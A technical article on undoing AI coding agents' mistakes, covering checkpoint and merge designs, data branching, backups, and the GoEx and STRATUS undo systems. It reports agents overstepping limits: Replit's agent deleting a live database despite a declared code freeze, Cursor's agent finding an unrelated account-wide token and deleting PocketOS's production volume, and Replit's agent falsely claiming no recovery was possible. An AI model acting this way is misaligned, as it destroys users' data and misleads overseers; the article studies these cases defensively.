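Hermes Agent does more to protect the user's own edits during a rollback. Each time one of its two editing tools writes a file, it records a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. On rollback, it skips and lists any files that no longer match their hashes. It also takes a snapshot just before restoring, so the user can reverse the rollback. With the `--all` option, it restores everything, including files the user has edited.

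The shell commands that trigger a Hermes snapshot include `rm`, `mv`, `sed -i` (which edits a file in place), output redirects and the destructive Git commands. However, the hashes cover only edits made with the editing tools, so a file that the agent changed with `sed -i` would not match its hash. According to Nous Research's description, the default rollback would skip that file as if the user had edited it. Using `--all` would reverse the change but also overwrite the user's real edits. Hermes also lets the agent continue if a snapshot fails, so a user can't assume that one exists.

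Docker's *Snapshots* describes a cruder design that is safer in one way, because the agent compares the whole working folder between turns and so detects changes made by editing tools, shell commands or scripts. But it copies the project's ignore rules, so a rollback would not restore ignored logs or datasets, and it does nothing in a folder that isn't a Git project. Docker describes no protection for edits the user makes during a turn. The `/undo` command restores files but leaves the conversation unchanged.

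With Hermes and Docker, one snapshot usually covers a whole turn. If the agent makes a good edit to the training script and then damages the configuration file in the same turn, restoring the whole snapshot removes both changes. Hermes also lets the user restore only the damaged file.

### Recovering a file after someone else has edited it

These designs differ most over later work. Besides whole-file restoration and the three-way merge, Waghmare and Sufi tested a more cautious rule, which restores the saved file only if nobody has changed it since the agent's edit. They tried all three on four versions of a text file, with plain or accented text and two kinds of line ending, in four scenarios, making 48 trials in all. In three of the scenarios the agent's edit went through:

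| Later edit by someone else | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if unchanged since the agent's edit | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored, 4 of 4 | Original restored, 4 of 4 | Original restored, 4 of 4 |
| In a separate paragraph | Later edit erased, 4 of 4 | Leaves the file alone, 4 of 4 | Agent's edit removed and later edit kept, 4 of 4 |
| On the same line | Later edit erased, 4 of 4 | Leaves the file alone, 4 of 4 | Leaves the file alone, 4 of 4 |

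In the fourth scenario the test program could not save a copy beforehand, and it stopped the agent from making the edit at all.

Restoring the whole file was the only method that removed the agent's change every time, but it also erased the later edits. Hermes Agent's default is similar to the method in the middle column, which never lost later work but left the agent's mistake in place whenever anyone had edited the file since.

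The team's training script shows how the merge manages to do both. At one o'clock the agent changes the learning-rate schedule. At four, a colleague notices that the script evaluates the model on its own training data and fixes that. At five the team wants the agent's change gone:

| Line | Saved original | After the agent's edit | Current file | After the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `data = "corpus_v2"` | `data = "corpus_v2"` | `data = "corpus_v2"` | `data = "corpus_v2"` |
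| 2 | `schedule = "cosine"` | `schedule = "linear"` | `schedule = "linear"` | `schedule = "cosine"` |
| 3 | `steps = 20000` | `steps = 20000` | `steps = 20000` | `steps = 20000` |
| 4 | `batch_size = 64` | `batch_size = 64` | `batch_size = 64` | `batch_size = 64` |
| 5 | `eval_data = "train"` | `eval_data = "train"` | `eval_data = "validation"` | `eval_data = "validation"` |

The merge compares the saved original and the current file with the agent's version. Lines 1, 3 and 4 are the same in all three, so they stay. On line 2, only the original differs, so the agent must have changed that line and nobody has touched it since. The merge restores the original line. On line 5, only the current file differs, so that change came later and the merge keeps it. Restoring the whole saved file would have put `"train"` back on line 5, and the team would have gone on evaluating the model on its training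 data.

If the colleague had instead changed line 2 to `"linear_warmup"`, all three versions of that line would differ. The merge program would leave the file for a person to settle, because it has no way to determine whether the colleague wanted the cosine schedule back or a better linear one. Real merge programs compare blocks of neighbouring lines, so edits on adjacent lines can conflict too.

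A clean merge can still break a script. Suppose the colleague's four o'clock change was a new line at the end, `warmup_steps = 500`, which only the linear schedule accepts. The merge would restore the cosine schedule, keep the new line and report no conflict, and the next run would crash. Waghmare and Sufi compared text, so their experiment couldn't detect such failures. After merging a script, the team should run its tests again.

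### Recovering Git and SQLite states

Waghmare and Sufi then ran six existing tools for Git and the SQLite database through sixteen scenarios, each with two sets of text, and got identical results when they repeated everything. Two tools only read data and changed nothing. The other four make changes, and each had an obvious way to undo them.

The obvious way to undo `git commit` is a soft reset, which moves the branch back one commit without changing the files or the staging area. This worked after an ordinary commit, even when the staged and working versions of a file differed. It failed when the commit completed a merge. During a merge, Git keeps files that record which commit is being merged in. Committing deletes these files, and in both trials the soft reset did not restore them, although the branch, staging area and project files all matched their state before the commit.

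The loss is easy to miss because the folder looks right and the next commit will contain the right text. But Git will record that commit as an ordinary one with one parent, so later merges will treat the other branch as if nobody had ever merged it, and may raise the same conflicts again.

The soft reset also went wrong when a colleague had committed after the agent. It moved the branch back one commit, which removed the colleague's commit from the branch instead of the agent's. The colleague's file was still on disk. In both trials, a guard that first checked whether the branch still ended at the agent's commit prevented the reset and preserved the later work.

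Unstaging a file had a similar gap. Adding the file again restored the staging area if everything in the file had been staged. But if the user had staged an earlier version and then kept editing, adding the file again staged the newer version and lost the user's selection in both trials.

Undoing an agent's action can destroy work that others did after it. In two SQLite trials, the agent created a table, somebody else added a row to it, and the agent then undid its action by dropping the table. Both times, the database matched its original state exactly, but the other person's row was gone. A test that only compared the database before and after would have passed this undo. A guard that checked for later rows prevented the drop, and the row survived.

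Changing existing rows called for a different method. The tool commits each change before it returns, so SQLite's own `ROLLBACK` command finds no open transaction to cancel. Waghmare and Sufi saved the old value beforehand and wrote a reverse update that applies only if the agent's value is still there. If the agent had wrongly changed training run 7 from `done` to `failed`, for example, the reverse update would be:

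```
UPDATE runs SET status = 'done'
WHERE id = 7 AND status = 'failed';
```

If a colleague has since marked the run `rerunning`, no row matches the condition and the colleague's value stays. This worked in all six trials. Two had no later change, two had a later change to a different row, and two had a later change to the same row, where the update correctly did nothing.

Each scenario had two deterministic trials, so these counts show that a failure can happen, and how, but not how often it would happen in real projects. Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to test particular undo commands and wrote the guards and merges themselves. A team that installs only their classifier, which rates how recoverable a tool call is, gets none of these protections.

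### What a checkpoint would have saved of 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer claimed on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his live project files in 103 seconds. Press reports all rely on that post, which has since disappeared, and none independently confirms it. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* puts "allegedly" in its headline. The reported mechanism is still plausible, and the details are specific enough to test the checkpoint designs against.

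TechRadar's *'I broke something'* gives the fullest account. The developer had asked the agent for eleven repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data, and had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. For the eleventh, the agent had to delete and rebuild a test copy of the project. The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location, in this case the live files.

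According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, the agent wrote a Python deletion script and guarded it against following symbolic links. A junction is a different kind of link, so the script followed the junctions and deleted files in the directories they pointed to. It removed 55,550 files, of which 7,332 were ordinary files in the old test copy it was supposed to delete.

Git couldn't help, because the script had also deleted the folders in which the local repository keeps its contents and history. Git's list of 7,221 file paths survived, without the files. Commenters on Reddit blamed the developer for not pushing his work to a remote server such as GitHub. That would have helped, but perhaps less than they thought, because Git can only restore files it tracks. A pushed copy would have returned at most the 7,221 listed files, as they stood at the last push. The other 41,000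 or so deleted files must have been untracked project files, probably data and results, or Git's own storage files, which can also number many thousands. The reports don't give the number of each.

Claude Code's checkpoints would have saved almost none of the deleted files. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* points out that checkpoints don't cover deletions by shell commands, and running a script is a shell command. According to Anthropic, rewinding in Claude Code versions before 2.1.216 wrote and deleted through links at the paths it tracked, so an undo could have damaged files elsewhere on the disk. Rewinding now skips links.

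Hermes Agent might have had a snapshot, partly by luck. Running a Python script doesn't trigger one, but creating a script with its editing tool does, so Hermes would probably have tried to save the script's folder shortly before the deletion. If that folder held both the live files and the test copy, it had more than 50,000 files and Hermes would have skipped it. Otherwise, the snapshot may have covered the wrong folder. Even a snapshot of the right folder would have left out every file over 10 MB, and options data often comes in large files.

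Docker's agent would probably have done best, provided it was working in the live folder. At the start of the turn, it would have saved the tracked files, along with untracked files that were neither ignored nor over 2 MiB, however the agent later deleted them. It stores these snapshots separately from the project's own Git repository, so they would have survived. But `/undo` might not have worked immediately, because Docker's snapshots need a Git project and Git doesn't recognise one whose internal folders are missing. The developer would probably have had to create an empty repository in the same place first.

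All of this assumes that the script didn't reach the home directory, where Hermes and Docker keep their stores. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a deletion that did reach it. An agent that runs under the user's account can delete anything the user can, including the snapshots. To recover the untracked files, the developer would have needed a copy that the agent's account couldn't delete.

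## Deleting data: copy-on-write datasets and the Replit and PocketOS deletions

Research datasets and databases are usually too big for Git, and their backups are often stored with the same provider and under the same account as the data. A team can give an agent its own branch of the data, so that a deletion there doesn't affect the original, and keep backups in case the agent deletes the original. Either protection fails if a person or a program deletes the saved data. Between July 2025 and April 2026, agents deleted at least three live databases, and each time the owner had to find out afterwards whether any copy had survived.

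### Branching a dataset in lakeFS

lakeFS is a version-control system for data in object storage, the kind of cloud storage that holds each file as one object and replaces it whole instead of editing it in place. lakeFS keeps its own record of which object belongs to which file name, and each commit saves a version of that record. A branch, as lakeFS defines it, is a pointer to a commit plus a set of uncommitted changes, so creating one copies no data. When an agent changes a file on its branch, lakeFS stores the new version as a new object, and the other branches go on using the old one. When the agent deletes a file, its branch loses an entry in the record but the object stays in storage.

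Suppose the team keeps last spring's logs in lakeFS and the agent deletes them directly on `main`, the branch everyone shares. What happens next depends on the clean-up job, which lakeFS calls garbage collection. The sample rules in lakeFS's *Garbage Collection* keep deleted objects for 21 days on `main`, 7 days on a development branch and 14 days elsewhere. Under those rules, the deletion would go like this:

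1. On 1 June the agent deletes the logs from `main` and commits. The newest version of `main` no longer lists them, but the previous commit does, so reverting the agent's commit brings them back.
2. For the next 21 days the objects stay in storage and the team keeps paying for them. If the agent deleted the logs to free up space, it has not freed any.
3. After 22 June, the next run of the job marks the logs for removal by writing their names to a list. It then sweeps, which means deleting the objects on the list.
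4. The old commit still exists and still lists the logs, but anyone who tries to read them gets the error "410 Gone". Unless someone has a copy elsewhere, the loss is now final.

By default, lakeFS keeps every committed object forever, so steps 3 and 4 happen only if someone has set retention rules and the job runs. The job can mark objects for deletion in one run and delete them in a later one, which gives someone time to read the list first. If the team wants something on the list back, it should stop the job before reverting the commit, because the job may still delete an object that is revived while it is running.

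The retention period covers only committed objects. If the agent uploads new measurements at noon and deletes them at two without committing in between, the job removes them the first time it runs after a short grace period, measured in hours. The job never removes a file that the newest version of any branch still lists, even after the retention period ends, so a forgotten branch from May would keep the logs indefinitely. lakeFS recommends deleting such stale branches to save storage, which is sensible, but a team should first check that nobody is relying on one by accident.

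lakeFS can also import files that stay in their original location, and garbage collection never touches these. But an agent with a credential for that location could delete them directly, and every branch that refers to them would lose them at the same moment. The same is true of lakeFS's own storage, so the agent should have a lakeFS login and no key to the storage underneath.

### What thirty branches cost

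Suppose thirty agents each get a branch of a 10 TB dataset and each rewrites 1% of it. The extra storage is

$$30 \times 0.01 \times 10\ \text{TB} = 3\ \text{TB},$$

compared with 300 TB for thirty full copies. At $0.015 per gigabyte per month, the price for storage buckets in Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide from a company that hosts applications and databases, that comes to $45 a month against $4,500.

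This calculation assumes that the rewritten 1% sits in 1% of the objects. If the dataset is 10,000 files of 1 GB and each agent corrects one record in every file, lakeFS stores every file again for every branch, and the total is back to 300 TB. An agent can avoid this by writing its corrections to a small separate file. Repeated edits also increase storage, so an agent that rewrites the same 1% ten times and commits each version uses 1 TB instead of 0.1 TB until garbage collection removes the old versions.

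### Branching a database in Neon

A database receives many small writes from several people at once, so storing whole files again after each change would not be practical. Neon hosts Postgres, a widely used open-source database. According to Neon (2025), the service tracks every change and keeps the history, typically for up to seven days. A user can create a branch from any moment in that history. The branch shares the data stored up to that moment and separately stores only later changes.

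Suppose that at two o'clock on Tuesday an agent deletes the records of forty training runs from the team's results database. Neon records this as one more change, and the state at one minute to two remains in the history. A colleague notices on Thursday. She creates a branch from just before the deletion, connects a temporary server to it and finds the forty rows, while everyone else goes on using the live database. At this point she can do one of two things:

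- She can promote the branch, so that it replaces the live database. The rows come back, but everything the team entered between Tuesday and Thursday is gone from the live version.
- She can copy the forty rows from the branch into the live database, which keeps the later work. This takes more care if other tables refer to the deleted rows.

By the following Tuesday afternoon, the seven-day window has closed and Neon can no longer create a branch from before the deletion. Such a branch should still hold the rows if it was made before then. Someone who discovers a deletion on the sixth day should therefore create the branch before investigating.

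Neon deliberately offers no equivalent of the merge that rescued the colleague's fix to the training script, because merging two diverged databases "is not safe or well-defined in Postgres". For instance, two branches might each give the number 812 to a different training run. Teams instead try a change on a branch and then run the same change, usually as a script, on the live database. Neon also recommends taking a snapshot of the live database before replacing it, so that the replacement can be undone.

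### The Replit deletion, July 2025

Replit is a service where users describe an application and an agent builds and runs it. In May 2025 it introduced App History, which ties each saved version of an application's code to a Neon branch of its database. Two months later, Replit's agent deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin was using it to build. Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

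Lemkin had declared a code freeze and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. But the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and nothing enforced it. The agent also had direct access to the live data, because Replit then used one database for both development and production. SaaStr says it had never occurred to the team that the two were the same. After some queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent later attributed this to panic, though an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of its cause.

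When Lemkin then asked about recovery, the agent replied that rollback did not support databases and that it had destroyed all versions. In posts that LatestLY (2025) reproduces, Lemkin went on to write that the agent was wrong "and the rollback did work". Fortune instead reports that he recovered the data manually. According to NDTV (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the service had backups that users could restore with one click. He also promised Lemkin a refund.

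Replit had already documented the feature Lemkin needed. The Stack (2025) quotes a description of rollback that includes "any database changes". But the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback, so its answer about recovery was presumably a guess. A user who believed it might have started again from nothing or let the retention window close. Lemkin told Fortune that next time he would challenge such a claim.

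Replit responded by separating development and production databases, giving the agent access to the documentation and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation probably matters most, because the agent's ordinary mistakes then affect data that nobody needs. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, users can now restore a development database to one of the agent's checkpoints, if they remember to select the database as well as the files. They can restore a production database to any moment in the past 7 days on the cheaper Core plan, or 28 days on the Pro and Teams plans. Downgrading from Pro to Core shortens the window to 7 days.

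A production database and the application's code are restored separately, so a user who wants both from the same moment has to restore each of them and publish the application again.

### The PocketOS deletion, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post by its founder, Crane, describes what happened on 24 April 2026. Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the system. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway. To do so, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but the token allowed every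 operation in the account.

The agent sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the identifier of a volume that held the production database. Crane says the whole episode took nine seconds. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

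Crane believed that the backups were deleted too, since Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system was still billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database. When he wrote his post, more than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

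Railway's statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, came a few days later and reports that the customer was "back up with all their data". Crane also confirmed the recovery in a message of 27 April, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), which says that Railway's chief executive had just told him the data was recovered. Crane wrote his account before the recovery and Abdelwahab wrote his after it, which explains most of the differences between them. But they also disagree about the backups. Crane thought the request had destroyed them, while Abdelwahab writes that it only made them look unavailable in Railway's interface. He adds that Railway keeps separate off-site copies of every customer's data in case of disasters such as hardware failure, but he doesn't specify which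 copy Railway used for the recovery.

Nobody has published a count of the recovered rows. By Monday the rental businesses had been working from the three-month-old copy for two days, so someone must have had to combine the new bookings with the recovered data. Neither account describes how that went.

If someone had deleted the volume through Railway's website, the customer could have restored it without help within 48 hours. The API that the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes and to backups. The change looks like the most useful one to come out of the incident, because it works regardless of the agent's reasoning or which credential it found.

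The token is harder to fix. Crane complains that every Railway token effectively gives full control. Abdelwahab replies that there were narrower tokens, limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but admits that the website didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have stopped the request. But Crane needed one that could manage domains for the live service, and none of the scopes Abdelwahab lists limits a token to one kind of operation, so a token limited to production might well have deleted the volume too.

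### When the same provider could not help

Other Railway customers lost data in the same weeks, and some were told it couldn't be recovered. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer with two volumes attached to one database tried to fix the conflict through the same `volumeDelete` request and deleted the wrong one. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the support thread, ends with a Railway employee's reply that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Perhaps no off-site copy existed, or perhaps nobody looked for one. Customers can't tell which, so anyone planning for a deletion should assume the provider will recover nothing.

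Recovery also depends on where the deletion happens. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the Railway customer docrocket-mad had run a command inside the database that removed all its tables. He pointed to Railway's statement about PocketOS and asked for the same recovery. The reply marked as the solution explained that Railway keeps a snapshot for the deletion of a whole volume. Here the volume was intact, and Postgres had carried out a valid command. A 48-hour delay on volume deletions would not have helped him either. Most mistakes an agent makes in a research database will be wrong `DELETE` or `DROP` commands like this one, and recovering from them takes a history of the database's own changes, like Neon's.

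Backups also can't help if they were all made after the data was deleted. In the thread *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected* (mycal2), Railway's staff found that someone or something had deleted the rows before the oldest surviving backup was made, so every backup held an empty database. Staff recovered the data another way, but a routine restore could not have worked.

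At least one reported deletion never took place. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026), a user wrote that Railway's own agent had told him it had erased a volume and that he might want to look for a backup. His screenshots showed the change marked "Discarded". Railway's agent only stages such changes for a person to apply, and nobody had applied this one. Since an agent can be wrong both about whether data was lost and about whether it can be recovered, the team should check the storage system itself first.

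### Where the surviving copy was

According to the developer alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Claude Code deleted the database of his online course platform, DataTalks.Club, on 26 February 2026. He managed his servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud infrastructure using a state file that lists what exists. He had changed computers and left the state file behind, so Terraform started creating duplicates of everything. He asked the agent to remove the duplicates and meanwhile copied over the old state file. The agent unpacked it, replaced the current one with it and ran `terraform destroy`. Because the old file listed the live platform's infrastructure, the command destroyed the platform, including its database.

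The automated snapshots disappeared from his account along with the database. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot he couldn't see, probably from two o'clock that morning, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The platform's table of answers alone had 1,943,200 rows. Faster support now adds about 10% to his cloud bill. The agent had earlier advised him to keep his new project apart from the platform, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

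| | Replit, July 2025 | DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agent reached the live data | One database for development and production | An old state file that listed the live platform | An account-wide token in an unrelated file |
| What the customer saw of the backups | An agent's claim that none were left | No snapshots in the console | No recent backups |
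| What brought the data back | Replit's rollback | A snapshot visible only to Amazon | A copy that Railway recovered |
| Time to recovery | About a day, going by the posts | 24 hours | About three days |

In the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, one request removed both the data and every recent backup the customer could see. The surviving copy belonged to the provider, and the agent's credentials gave no access to it. The customers hadn't arranged this or known about it. A laboratory can get the same protection deliberately by keeping a backup under a separate account whose credentials never appear on any machine where an agent runs. The backup system should fetch the data itself, using read access to the live database. If the agent's machine sends the copies instead, it needs a credential for the backup store, and an agent could find that credential as easily as Cursor's agent found the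 Railway token.

According to Railway's guide, only database dumps exported off-site survive the deletion of a project or volume. But its recipe for automating those dumps first has the user create the storage bucket in the same project. A store outside Railway, which the guide also suggests, is safer for a team worried about an agent with an account-wide token. An outside backup also protects against the provider's own mistakes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) recounts how Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the infrastructure of a $124 billion fund. Copies in other regions did not prevent the deletion, but the fund kept its data because it had a backup with another company.

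A retention lock gives stricter protection by preventing the storage service from deleting a file before a set date. ScyllaDB's *Retention Lock* describes this for database backups in Google's object storage. There is an "unlocked" mode, in which someone with the right permission can still shorten the period, and a "locked" mode, in which even the account owner can't delete a file before the date. Locked mode suits raw measurements well but makes mistakes expensive, because nobody can delete 50 TB of accidental backups early.

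### Testing a restore before it is needed

A backup stored in the right place can still fail. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed the new season of the reality competition *The Challenge Sverige* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had vanished from the production company's server. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, unnamed sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet claimed that the company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to the server. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4 at first knew nothing of this and, after an investigation, blamed human error at Mastiff and "not AI". Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* quotes TV4's programme director calling the agent story untrue.

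The agent's part is therefore unconfirmed, and the incident is not evidence about how agents behave. TV4 has confirmed that the edit was lost, the backup failed and the raw footage survived. Editors can re-edit the season from that footage, but it will take months of work.

The developer of DataTalks.Club admits that he had never tested restoring a working database from a backup. A program now creates a new database from the latest backup every night, runs a simple query on it and then stops it, so that a recent replica is always ready. Railway's guide recommends a similar drill, in which someone restores a dump into a scratch database, compares the row counts with production and records how long the restore took and how old the dump was. A restore time of nine hours is fine for last spring's logs but probably not for the database that a running experiment writes to. The drill should also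 check that the expected data is there, because mycal2's empty backups would have restored without an error.

All of this has to be in place before the agent makes its mistake. Railway's point-in-time recovery can return a database to any moment in roughly the past four weeks, but its history starts only when a customer turns it on. The security company Rubrik sells a "rewind" that reverses agents' changes to files, databases and code, but it relies on snapshots of systems that the customer already monitors with Rubrik's product, IT Brew (2026) reports. Restoring a backup can also do damage. Restoring one of Railway's volume backups removes all the newer ones, so a team that picks too old a backup may lose the one it needed. Point-in-time recovery is safer because it creates a second database and leaves the original running.

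### Retention windows for research data

A retention window helps only if it is longer than the time people take to notice a loss and act on it. Someone may notice a deleted results table within an hour, when the next plot fails. But a deleted folder of old logs may go unnoticed until a reviewer asks about it eight months later. By then, the data would be gone under every retention policy described so far except lakeFS's default, which keeps everything.

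Raw measurements deserve the most protection, because a laboratory often can't make them again. An agent never needs to change them, so they can stay in locked storage with a second copy under another account, while the agent works on a branch. If the agent damages everything on the branch, the laboratory is at worst in TV4's position and has to redo the analysis.

Copy-on-write saves almost no space for training checkpoints, the copies of a model's parameters saved during training. Training changes nearly every parameter, so each checkpoint is new data. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, a checkpoint is 140 GB, and a hundred of them take 14 TB, or $210 a month at Railway's price. That is cheap compared with the training itself, though larger models and more frequent saving quickly raise the bill. It might be reasonable to keep the final checkpoint and a few milestones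 for as long as the results matter, and give the others a window of two or three weeks. If the team has kept the code, the data and an earlier checkpoint, it can also make up for a lost checkpoint by training again from the earlier one.

Checkpoints and logs are also what an agent is most likely to delete on purpose, because they fill disks. An undoable deletion leaves the disk as full as before, so an agent told to free space may look for a way to delete permanently. The agent needs another way to get space, such as moving old files to cheaper storage where it can add files but not remove them. A scheduled job that the agent can't start or reconfigure can then empty that storage when the retention window ends. Permission to shorten the window should be treated as permission to delete permanently, since an agent that can set retention to zero days can make any deletion permanent at the next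 clean-up.

Logs are small enough to compress and keep for a year, but they need an extra precaution because they often contain user names, email addresses or passwords that nobody meant to store, which would be kept just as long.

### Data that the law requires to be erased

The law can require the permanent deletion of personal data, which these systems prevent. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, in certain circumstances, to have an organisation erase their data without undue delay. It makes an exception for scientific research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair, but a laboratory can't assume that the exception covers every request. One reason lakeFS gives for adding retention rules is that its users may be legally required to dispose of personal information.

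Suppose a participant withdraws from a study, and her answers are in a file with those of 400 others. Deleting her lines on `main` creates a new version of the file, but the old version stays in storage with her answers. To erase them, the team has to remove the old version from the newest state of every branch, wait for the retention period to end or shorten it, and run garbage collection. If the team imported the file from other storage, it must also delete the original there. Shortening the retention period for `main` leaves less time to undo other changes on that branch, so personal data should have its own repository with a short retention period.

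Datahike is a database that keeps its earlier versions. Its documentation warns users not to rely on garbage collection to comply with the regulation. Garbage collection removes old snapshots, but the ones it retains keep all their data. Deleting one person's records takes a separate operation, which Datahike calls purging.

Erasing data from backups is harder still, especially if they are locked. If the laboratory locks its backups for 90 days, nobody can remove the participant's answers from them until the lock expires. Restoring an old backup can also bring the answers back after the team has erased them everywhere else. The laboratory therefore needs to keep a list of completed erasures, containing only participant numbers, and repeat those erasures after every restore.

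One common solution is to encrypt each participant's data with its own key. When a participant withdraws, the laboratory destroys her key, and her answers become unreadable in every branch, snapshot and backup, including the locked ones. The erasure is final only if the keys have few copies and no long retention window. The key store is therefore the one place where an agent's mistake could destroy data in all the backups, so no agent should have a credential that can delete from it.

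## Undoing calls to outside services: GoEx, STRATUS and repeated payments

A laboratory can snapshot its own sandbox and database, but it can't snapshot a bank, a chat service or a cloud provider. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, leaves checkpoints out of its comparison partly for this reason. When an agent posts a message or pays an invoice, the usual way to undo the action is to send the service another request that reverses it. This works only if such a request exists and the agent sends the right one.

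### GoEx: checking the result instead of the request

In 2024 the normal safeguard was for a person to read and approve a model's proposed action before it ran. In the Berkeley paper *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that it is often easier to let the action run and check the result. People find code hard to read, but they can usually recognise a wrong result. Someone who asks for a chart of last week's training runs can see whether it looks right much faster than they can check the code that drew it.

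Patil and colleagues compare judging an action by its result to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, and admit that an audit report might call for checking the process. Research often does too. If the team's training script evaluates the model on its own training data, the accuracy will look excellent, and nobody will find the fault by looking at that number.

Checking an action afterwards also requires a way to handle a bad result. GoEx, a program for running actions that a model generates, offers undo and damage confinement, which limits in advance how much harm an action can do. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to their bank account.

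For undo, GoEx pairs each action with a reverse action, in a way that depends on where the action takes place:

- **Web services.** GoEx keeps a table of calls and their reverse calls. If a call isn't in the table, GoEx prompts the model to write a reverse and records whether it worked. Developers who need guarantees can fill in the table themselves and limit the model to the calls in it.
- **Databases.** The model can write a statement that reverses the change, or GoEx can leave the transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back.
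- **Files.** The model can write a reverse command, or GoEx can save versions with Git. Either way, GoEx confines the agent to one folder inside a Git repository.

Leaving a database transaction open allows exact restoration, but other users may have to wait until someone decides whether to keep the change. A reverse statement written by the model avoids this wait, but it may be wrong. GoEx first tests it on a miniature database, which the model also writes. Suppose an agent marks all of March's training runs as `archived`, and the model's reverse statement sets them back to `done`. This passes the test if every run in the miniature database was originally `done`. But if some runs in the real database were `failed`, the undo would record them as successes.

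For web services, the policy is to "allow the LLM to be wrong at most once" about each call. One mistake is tolerable when sending a chat message but not when deleting the only copy of something. The name of a call also may not be enough to identify how to reverse it. Patil and colleagues point out that a function for deleting Slack messages might take the number to delete, so calling the right function with the wrong number could also remove a colleague's messages.

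Some calls need preparation before they can be undone. If an email service doesn't let an outside program restore deleted mail, GoEx could save a local copy before deleting it. A local copy doesn't help undo sending an email, though. Patil and colleagues' main example is an assistant that emails sensitive information to the wrong person, and the recipient may have read the email by the time the user checks the result.

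When an action can't be undone, GoEx restricts access, for instance by letting the agent read email but not send it. It also uses a simple text search to find the services named in the user's request, and gives the agent credentials only for those. This is crude, since a request might mention a bank without calling for a payment. But an agent confined this way would probably never have had the Railway token used to delete PocketOS's database. Patil and colleagues describe a design and don't measure how often the reverse calls work.

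### How STRATUS undoes a failed repair

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built undo into *STRATUS*, a system that repairs failures in online services without human involvement. One agent detects the failure and another diagnoses it, and neither can change anything. A mitigation agent then attempts a repair, and an undo agent reverses it if it fails. The services run on Kubernetes, a common platform for running programs across many machines.

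STRATUS records the mitigation agent's changes on a stack, a list where the newest entry comes off first. A failed repair might go like this:

1. The agent deletes a pod, which is a running copy of a program. STRATUS puts the deletion on the stack along with the state to return to.
2. The agent changes a deployment, the description that tells Kubernetes how to run a program. STRATUS adds the change and the deployment's earlier state.
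3. The agent changes the same deployment again, and STRATUS adds a third entry.
4. The repair fails. The undo agent reverses the second change to the deployment, then the first, and then the deletion.

The undo agent works down the stack without making any decisions. This is possible because Kubernetes continually adjusts the running system to match its stored description. Restoring an old description is therefore usually enough to bring back the old system, but banks don't offer their customers a similar mechanism.

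### The no-regression rule

STRATUS decides whether to keep a repair by a rule that Chen and colleagues call transactional no-regression. It scores how badly the system is doing in state $s$:

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

Here $A$ is the set of active alerts, $V$ the set of broken service agreements and $L$ the set of unhealthy machines, and the weights $w_1$ to $w_3$ determine how much each counts. A complete outage scores infinity. The agent may issue up to 20 commands in one attempt. STRATUS keeps the changes if the final score is no higher than the starting score, and otherwise undoes them all.

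In one example from Chen and colleagues, an agent installs a faulty version of a program. The score rises from 15 to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS undoes the attempt and the score returns to 15. In another, the agent takes a machine out of service and moves its work elsewhere. The score rises from 12 to 18 but ends at 9, so STRATUS keeps the change.

They prove that the score never exceeds its starting level between attempts. The proof is short because it assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. The proof doesn't cover what happens during an attempt. While the score was 30, customers' requests were presumably failing, and undoing the change wouldn't make those requests succeed.

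The score can also miss damage. If an agent switched off a nightly backup that no alert monitored, the score wouldn't change, so STRATUS wouldn't undo the action even though it could.

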